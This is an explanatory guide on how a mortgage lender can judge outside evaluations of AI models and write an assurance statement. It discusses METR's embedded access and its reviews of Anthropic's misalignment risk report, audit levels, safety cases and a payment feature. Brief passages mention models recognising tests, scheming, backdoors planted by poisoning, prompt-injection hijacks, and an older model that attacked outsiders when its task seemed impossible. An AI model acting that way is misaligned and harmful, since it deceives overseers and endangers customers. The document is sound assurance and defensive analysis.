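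On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto publication. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

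| Arrangement | Access | Control over what appears |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 | Ten working days through an API, plus some internal information | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's embedded team | More limited rights to publish |
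| OpenAI's four assessors | Within a scope agreed with each | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

#### What happened to the evidence

METR's first assessment under its new access was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

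METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, but can't check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion. The full text might not let them check this either, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

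Deeper access therefore helps a deployer less directly than it helps the evaluator. The lender gets a conclusion from people who have seen far more of the model than before, but it has to trust their judgement because it can't follow their reasoning step by step.

#### Who pays the evaluators

That trust depends partly on independence. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should have expertise in testing leading models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's independence is less clear than METR's. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it may do better commercially if its clients trust the models it evaluates. A deployer should know about this connection, although it doesn't show that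 Accenture's findings will be biased. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Access doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reported.

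Preparing for an outside evaluation can reveal problems before the evaluators reach any conclusion. Anthropic came across the fourth of its hacking incidents while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, contains the company's argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. The argument has several layers:

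- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.
- Misalignment that appears only in particular situations might have gone unnoticed, but the expected harm from it is low.
- Monitoring and other controls would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most of the misalignment that remains.

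Anthropic lists weaknesses in its case, including the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the second layer, because the company relies partly on tests to show that it hasn't missed misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk from its models as of July, but mainly because those models had limited capabilities, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

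The reason for a low risk rating affects how long the rating lasts. A bank might rate a trainee as a low fraud risk because he doesn't yet know how to make a payment. That rating lapses when he learns, whereas one based on close supervision could continue. METR's agreement, like the trainee's rating, rests on limited capability, and Anthropic has released two newer generations of models since July. An argument from limited capability also needs an upper limit on what the model can do, which is hard to establish. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's June release and couldn't set a limit from the results.

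Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before METR received employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did not, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A deployer that read only the public report would probably have formed too favourable a view.

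The lender also needs to know that "low risk" in the risk report refers to catastrophes, which Anthropic considers more likely to come from its own internal use of the models than from customers' use. A model that persuaded 20,000 borrowers to take longer loans than they needed would do serious harm, but neither the risk report nor METR's review was designed to detect this.

#### Agreement with the conclusion but not the evidence

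METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Given only the report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because it also had its own test results and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

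METR returned to the subject in November, with much better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A salesperson could truthfully tell the lender that METR had agreed with Anthropic all three times. The lender should therefore read at least the summary of an outside review, and look for the evaluator's reasons as well as its verdict.

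### Grading the audit as well as the company

These reviews are hard to compare because each had its own terms. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a common scale of four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checks, with secure access to non-public information, on whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards.

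Level 1 audits examine particular systems over a limited period and resemble the better outside testing that vendors already arrange. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and look at the company as a whole. Level 4 checking is continuous, should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, and would be strong enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for leading developers generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The highest levels depend on methods that researchers still need to develop.

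The levels measure how thoroughly the auditor could examine the company, so a level 2 audit could produce a damning result and a level 1 audit a clean one. METR's October review, which involved no testing, would probably sit low on the scale. METR's embedded team has the kind of access that level 2 requires. A large deployer could use the scale when buying, for example by asking each vendor for a recent audit at level 1 or above and a list of what the auditors couldn't see.

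In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, whereas accountants broadly agree on how to count a company's cash. AI companies also don't usually make precise, standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Good scores on alignment tests are hard to interpret, because training may have taught the model to do well on the tests.

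Cotra's objection is strongest against a single grade that a busy customer might mistake for a safety rating, and weaker against audits of factual claims. An auditor doesn't need a settled science of misalignment to check whether a vendor monitors the traffic it claims to monitor, or whether it ran its published tests on the version it sold. The second check would also help close the gap between system cards and served models. Where the science is unsettled, Cotra's case for publishing the evidence is persuasive, because other researchers can then challenge the evaluator's interpretation. The heavy redactions in METR's November assessment show how far current practice is from publishing that evidence.

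METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that competitors will accept the same assessor. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw reasoning text. METR was studying the risk from agents used inside these companies, so the results don't rank the vendors' products for customers. A similar exercise on released models would help deployers more.

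### Whether the law should guarantee access

All these arrangements depend on the vendor's consent. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee discussed statutory access to models and independent verification in *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), published in November 2026. The government normally replies to select committee reports within two months, which would be by January 2027.

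A legal right of access for the institute would help deployers. The institute could test a model because of its importance to Britain, even if the vendor preferred to wait. Deployers could also expect certain models to have been checked independently, instead of searching each system card for mention of a check. If the law required the institute to publish a minimum set of facts, such as the version tested, the dates and the type of access, a lender could check them against the model it uses.

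But a statute might not have prevented the September interruption. The vendors are American, and one facing both a British legal duty and a contrary request from the White House might delay its UK launch until the two governments agreed. UK customers would then lose the model as well as the test. Compulsion could also lead vendors to share less. Anthropic gave the government testers unprotected models, classifier scores and, at critical times, daily contact with its engineers, but a vendor that resented a legal duty might supply only what the law listed.

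There is still a good case for a statutory minimum, because voluntary co-operation can continue above it. The minimum should include a right for the institute to publish its findings. If the institute could examine every model but share its findings only within government, the lender would know no more than it does now.

### Checking an outside report before relying on it

Suppose the lender's assistant runs on Claude Fable 5.2, and a manager wants to cite METR's October review as evidence about the model. The manager can judge how much the review can support by asking six questions.

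| Question | Why it matters | Answer for the October review |
|---|---|---|
| Did it cover the same snapshot? | A newer model may have new abilities and faults | No. It concerned the models Anthropic had in July, and Fable 5.2 came out in November |
| Did the same safeguards apply? | A filter can hide an ability or remove a harmful reply | The review tested no model, so it gives no result for Fable 5.2's safeguards |
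| What access did the evaluators have? | They can't report what they had no way to see | The internal risk report only |
| Who could edit or block it? | Inconvenient findings may be missing | Anthropic could do both, but did neither |
| How old is it? | Models and safeguards change within months | Nearly seven weeks by 5 December, but the models date from July |
| What hazard did it examine? | A finding about one hazard may say nothing about another | Catastrophic harm from misalignment, not misleading mortgage information |

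The lender can use the review as background in its hazard log. The review is a good reason not to rely on the vendor's alignment training alone, so it supports the decision to deny the assistant permission to move money. It doesn't support a claim that independent experts have found Fable 5.2 safe.

A report can still be useful despite a mismatch on the first question. If an older model from the same vendor attacked outsiders when its task seemed impossible, the lender has good reason to test the new one for similar behaviour. Good results from the older model are a much weaker reason to test less. Likewise, a model's failure at a dangerous task is more reassuring if it had no filters during the test.

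The lender should also check whether the evaluator had the right to disclose redactions. A report that lists its redactions is more useful than one that doesn't mention any, because silence could mean that there were none or that the evaluator wasn't allowed to disclose them.

If the published reports don't cover the lender's model, the lender can ask the vendor in writing which outside organisations tested this snapshot, whether they tested it with the safeguards that customers get, and whether the lender may read their reports under a confidentiality agreement. Even a small deployer can do this. The lender can file the reply, or a note that none came, with the vendor's other documents. It should ask again whenever it moves to a new snapshot.

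## Writing the assurance statement

The lender now has test results, a permission list, a hazard log and a folder of vendor documents. Few of the people who rely on the assistant will read them all. An assurance statement condenses them into a page or two, covering what the lender claims about the assistant, the evidence for that claim, and the conditions under which it lapses.

The security firm NCC Group (2026) notes in a presentation that ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, the international standard for systems and software assurance, always ties assurance to a claim. This means nobody can assure "the AI" in general.

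### What goes into it

Safety engineers often divide their reasoning into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a claim is a statement that is either true or false, and an argument is the reasoning that connects it to the evidence. The lender's evidence is that 3,000 test conversations produced no serious failures, but its claim is about 2 million conversations with customers. The argument is that the test questions resemble the customers' questions and that the assistant hasn't changed since the test. The claim could be false even though the test result is correct.

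The lender can check the first half of that argument against live conversations, but it has to take part of the second half on trust because the vendor controls the model. ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases* uses the word "assumption" for a claim that people accept without further backing, and readers can question an assumption only if the lender has written it down.

The context of use covers the version of the assistant, its users and its tasks. Leaving it vague causes trouble later. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes reviewers who couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and filters. If the lender's statement were equally unclear, nobody would know whether adding a filter made the test results out of date.

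The statement also needs limits (the harms and situations it doesn't cover), an expiry date, a list of events that end it sooner, and a named owner. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest that the decision-maker ask whether they understand each item and whether their decision depends on it. The lender's senior manager doesn't need to know how a language model calculates probabilities before signing, but does need to know how many customers the failure rate could affect. The manager should also first ask people inside and outside the firm to look for reasons the statement might be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends using both, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

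### Relying on a component someone else made

Engineers in other industries regularly make safety arguments about products that contain bought-in parts. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) proposes a "safety contract" for each part that states the property the supplier guarantees, the conditions under which it holds and how much confidence it warrants. A factory buying a pressure sensor can then judge whether the sensor is good enough for its own system.

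According to *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026), manufacturers of health IT systems for England's health service must give the hospital their safety case report, which sets out their reasoning, and identify any risk controls that they expect the hospital to operate.

AI vendors don't currently supply an equivalent for their models. Barrett and colleagues tried to use the closest substitute, Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). They imagined a robotics company that wanted a Gemini coding agent to write software for robots working alongside people. DeepMind's argument didn't transfer to this case because it assumed Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. It also concerned harm that the reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, whereas the robotics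 company's limit was $10 million, and it had weaknesses that DeepMind and outside reviewers had identified but nobody had resolved.

The researchers' new claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The claim applied only to one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. After any change to that combination, the agent could only propose code until it passed new tests. The researchers hadn't gathered the evidence for their new controls, and they listed the 1 in 10,000 figure as an open weakness because they hadn't derived it. They therefore changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work. The exercise is a good model for writing a claim, but it doesn't show that such a claim can be met.

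#### What to do when the maker keeps its evidence secret

Nuclear operators have long bought instruments whose makers won't share their designs. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), calls for evidence that the maker developed the device well and for independent checks of the finished device. If the maker's evidence has gaps, the operator must compensate with other measures and justify them.

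ONR accepts less secrecy about a device's source code when the device matters more to safety. In the least demanding of ONR's three safety classes, an operator may be able to use a device without seeing its code if the operator tests it more broadly. In the intermediate class, statistical testing may be an acceptable substitute once all reasonable attempts to get the code have failed. For the most important safety functions, ONR's example of suitable checks includes analysing the code. ONR considers that, even with good evidence, nobody can justifiably claim that a single computer-based safety system will fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

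The lender can adopt the principle that a component should have a less important role when there is less access to it, but not the thresholds, because ONR's approach relies on the devices being simple. A smart pressure gauge has a few fixed functions, whereas a language model can respond to almost any request a customer types.

#### Recording and monitoring an assumption

Lee and colleagues point out that a vendor's updates undermine the traditional assumption that a system stays the same after assurance. The lender therefore needs to record, for each assumption about the model, its exact wording, who supplied it, which claims depend on it, how the lender would notice if it became false, and what the lender would do then.

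For example, the lender assumes that the model name in its code always refers to the same snapshot. The vendor confirmed this in writing, and the lender's measured failure rates depend on it. The lender runs its regression set every week to check for changes. If the assistant gets a repayment charge wrong, the lender stops it answering questions about charges and investigates.

Engineers of self-driving vehicles call a measure of this kind a safety performance indicator. Each indicator has a threshold tied to a particular claim, and a breach is evidence against that claim. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, distinguish leading indicators, which give early warning, from lagging ones, which count harm that has already happened. The lender's refusal rate is a leading indicator, and upheld complaints are a lagging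 one.

Simply counting successes and failures can make a breach look unimportant. In Herd and Heinemann's basic formula, belief in a claim is *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2), where *r* is the number of successful checks and *s* the number of failures. After 12 successful weekly checks, belief is 12 ÷ 14, or 86%. If the next check fails, it drops only to 12 ÷ 15, or 80%. Herd and Heinemann therefore designed a rule that raises confidence gradually but cuts it immediately after a breach, and demonstrated it on a simulated traffic-cone detector. The lender can use a simpler rule, under which one breach suspends the claim until someone has investigated.

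### The lender's statement

Suppose the lender has chosen GPT-6 Astra and finished its tests. In a separate test of 3,000 questions about account figures, the assistant gave no wrong figures. The lender has also retested the assistant with customers who write in limited English.

The statement begins with its scope. It covers version 14 of the assistant, running on one fixed snapshot of GPT-6 Astra, when logged-in mortgage customers use it to ask questions and draft forms. The owner is the director of mortgage services. The statement expires on 7 March 2027, or earlier if any of these happens:

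- The lender changes the assistant's instructions, filters or tools.
- The vendor announces a change to the snapshot or its safeguards, or the weekly tests suggest one.
- Customers struggling to pay make up more than 5% of conversations, compared with 3% in the test sample.

| Subject | What the lender states | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | Fewer than 0.11% of conversations, with 95% confidence, if graders catch 90% of them. This allows up to 2,200 a year | Tested by the lender |
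| Account figures | Fewer than 0.1% wrong, with 95% confidence. This allows up to 600 conversations a year with a wrong figure | Tested by the lender |
| Smaller omissions | About 1% of conversations leave out something the customer needed, or roughly 20,000 a year | Tested by the lender |
| Other customers' records | The lender's software rejected every scripted attempt to reach them | Tested by the lender |
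| Money, accounts and forms | The assistant has no permission to move money, change an account or submit a form | Tested by the lender |
| Customers who write in limited English | Misleading replies in 1.6% of conversations, against 1.1% for others. The gap is probably no more than 1.2 points, and the lender's limit is 2 | Tested by the lender |
| Model outage | In a rehearsal, staff reached every customer with a deadline that week | Tested by the lender |
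| Prompt injection | Skilled attackers hijacked the model within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, so the lender assumes that it can happen | Confirmed by an outsider |
| Fixed snapshot | The model name in the lender's code always refers to the same snapshot | Stated by the vendor |
| Training data | The vendor filtered it to reduce personal information | Stated by the vendor |
| Match with the system card | Whether the vendor's published results describe the model that customers reach | Unknown |
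| Behaviour outside the tests | Whether the model would mislead customers in situations the tests left out | Unknown |

Each of the two measured 95% limits has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be almost 10%. The board should know this before it treats the limits as certain.

Gray Swan is the only outside organisation in the table. Its finding is unfavourable but supports the lender's decision to withhold permissions instead of relying on the model to resist attacks.

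A regulator may want the full statement with the test reports attached. A customer needs a much shorter version, such as "This assistant can get things wrong. Before you act on a charge, check it in your mortgage documents or ask our staff." The organisation must not promise more in the short version than in the full one.

### "The AI is safe"

Suppose the lender's marketing team writes this instead: "Our AI is safe. It comes from a certified vendor and independent experts have tested it. It passed 3,000 tests without a single failure, and a human is always in control." Much of this is true, but it would mislead readers.

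- "Our AI" could mean the model, version 14 of the assistant or whatever the lender runs next year.
- "Is safe" doesn't identify a harm, a use or a tolerable rate, so no test could prove it wrong. It also has no end date.
- "Certified vendor" describes the vendor's procedures, not the accuracy of its model.
- "Independent experts have tested it" leaves out what they found, which was that some attacks worked.
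- "Without a single failure" leaves out the 0.11% limit, the smaller omissions and the fact that graders can miss failures.
- "A human is always in control" is true of forms, which staff approve. Nobody reads the assistant's replies before the customer does.

The paragraph also doesn't name anyone who is responsible for it, or mention anything the lender doesn't know.

Public documents can mix precise and vague statements. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from October 2025, covers the government's chatbot, which ran on an Anthropic model. It names a responsible director and the exact model identifier, and limits the trial to 2,000 users for four weeks. It also acknowledges that nobody can guarantee the chatbot will resist every attempt to misuse it. But on accuracy, it describes the chatbot as "beating industry standards" without giving an error rate or naming the standards. DSIT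 didn't write the record as an assurance statement, but a reader couldn't use that phrase to decide whether to rely on an answer about tax. The team was plainer with users in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), which acknowledged that the chatbot "can make mistakes".

### Letting the assistant send payments

Now suppose the lender wants version 15 to send payments of up to £500 to any UK bank account when a customer asks. Nothing else changes.

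| Line in the statement | After the change | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Money, accounts and forms | False | Scripted attempts to exceed the £500 limit or pay from another customer's account |
| Serious failures | Lapses, because version 14 had no payment tool | A fresh test that includes payments, some of them impossible to complete properly |
| Account figures and smaller omissions | Lapse until retested | The regression set, then a larger sample if results have moved |
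| Other customers' records | Probably still true | A repeat of the scripted attempts |
| Customers who write in limited English | Doesn't cover payments | Payment conversations with this group |
| Model outage | Too narrow | A rehearsal with payments due that day |
| Prompt injection | Still true, but an attack can now take money | Repeated attacks that try to change the payee or amount |
| Fixed snapshot | Still the vendor's word, but more depends on it | A tested way to suspend payments after an alarm |
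| Training data and match with the system card | Unchanged | None for this change |
| Behaviour outside the tests | Still unknown, and the decision now depends on it | More than the lender can produce alone |

If customers make 100,000 payments a year this way and 3,000 varied test payments all go correctly, up to 100 payments a year, worth up to £50,000, could still be wrongful. That estimate covers only ordinary errors, not thefts by fraudsters who reuse a wording that works.

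The lender would also need legal advice on payment rules. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers software that writes up medical consultations, similarly tells health organisations to review any new function in case it changes the product's regulatory status.

### When the evidence isn't there

The payment plan depends on the assumption that the model won't send money against a customer's wishes in some situation the tests missed. The lender can't support this assumption and has five ways to respond.

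The lender can narrow the assistant's use. With the overpayment-only tool described earlier, a fraudster has little to gain by hijacking the assistant. Customers lose the convenience of paying other people through it, but the lender needs to know less about the model.

It can also add limits. For instance, its payment system could show the customer the payee and amount on a separate screen and wait for confirmation. This works even if the model misbehaves, provided the model can't write to the screen or confirm the payment itself. One strong limit is usually better than several weak ones. ONR warns inspectors about operators who combine low-grade computer safeguards and claim a large total reduction in risk.

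A third option is to switch models. Another closed model might have better outside evidence, but the lender would have to repeat its tests and would still depend on a vendor. With an open-weight model, the lender could keep its own copy and confirm that the file hasn't changed. Specialists could examine the model's internals, and nobody could withdraw it.

Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, argue that openness also has drawbacks. Attackers can use the weights to design better attacks, and there is no simple, robust way to repair a flaw in a model. A malicious developer could hide a trigger in a model by poisoning only a few training documents. Even if the developer publishes the training data, users can't practically confirm that it produced the weights they received, so they still have to trust the developer. The lender would also lose the vendor's filters and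 have to run the model or pay a host. An attacker could practise on an identical copy without the lender noticing.

Switching to open weights would therefore let the lender check the "fixed snapshot" claim itself instead of relying on the vendor's word, as long as it controls the servers. This would protect it well against silent updates and sudden retirements. It would help less with the worry about payments, because the lender still wouldn't know how the model behaves outside the tests. The lender could hire people to examine the model, but the AuditBench results suggest that having the weights doesn't guarantee finding a hidden behaviour.

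The lender could accept the risk openly. The owner would record the assumption, the largest plausible loss, who would bear it and when the acceptance ends. Accepting the risk is reasonable if the lender can reimburse every affected customer promptly. It is much harder to justify if a refund might come too late to prevent harm, because the board would be accepting a risk on behalf of people who haven't agreed to it.

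Finally, the lender could decide not to deploy the payment function. Version 14 would keep running unchanged, and customers would pay through the lender's existing website.

For this lender, the confirmation screen is the best choice. The assistant can prepare a payment, but only the customer can send it. The statement's line on money becomes "The assistant cannot send a payment that the customer has not confirmed", which the lender can test without knowing the model's weights. The limits also need a new line, because a customer might still confirm a payment to a fraudster after the assistant has given them false information.
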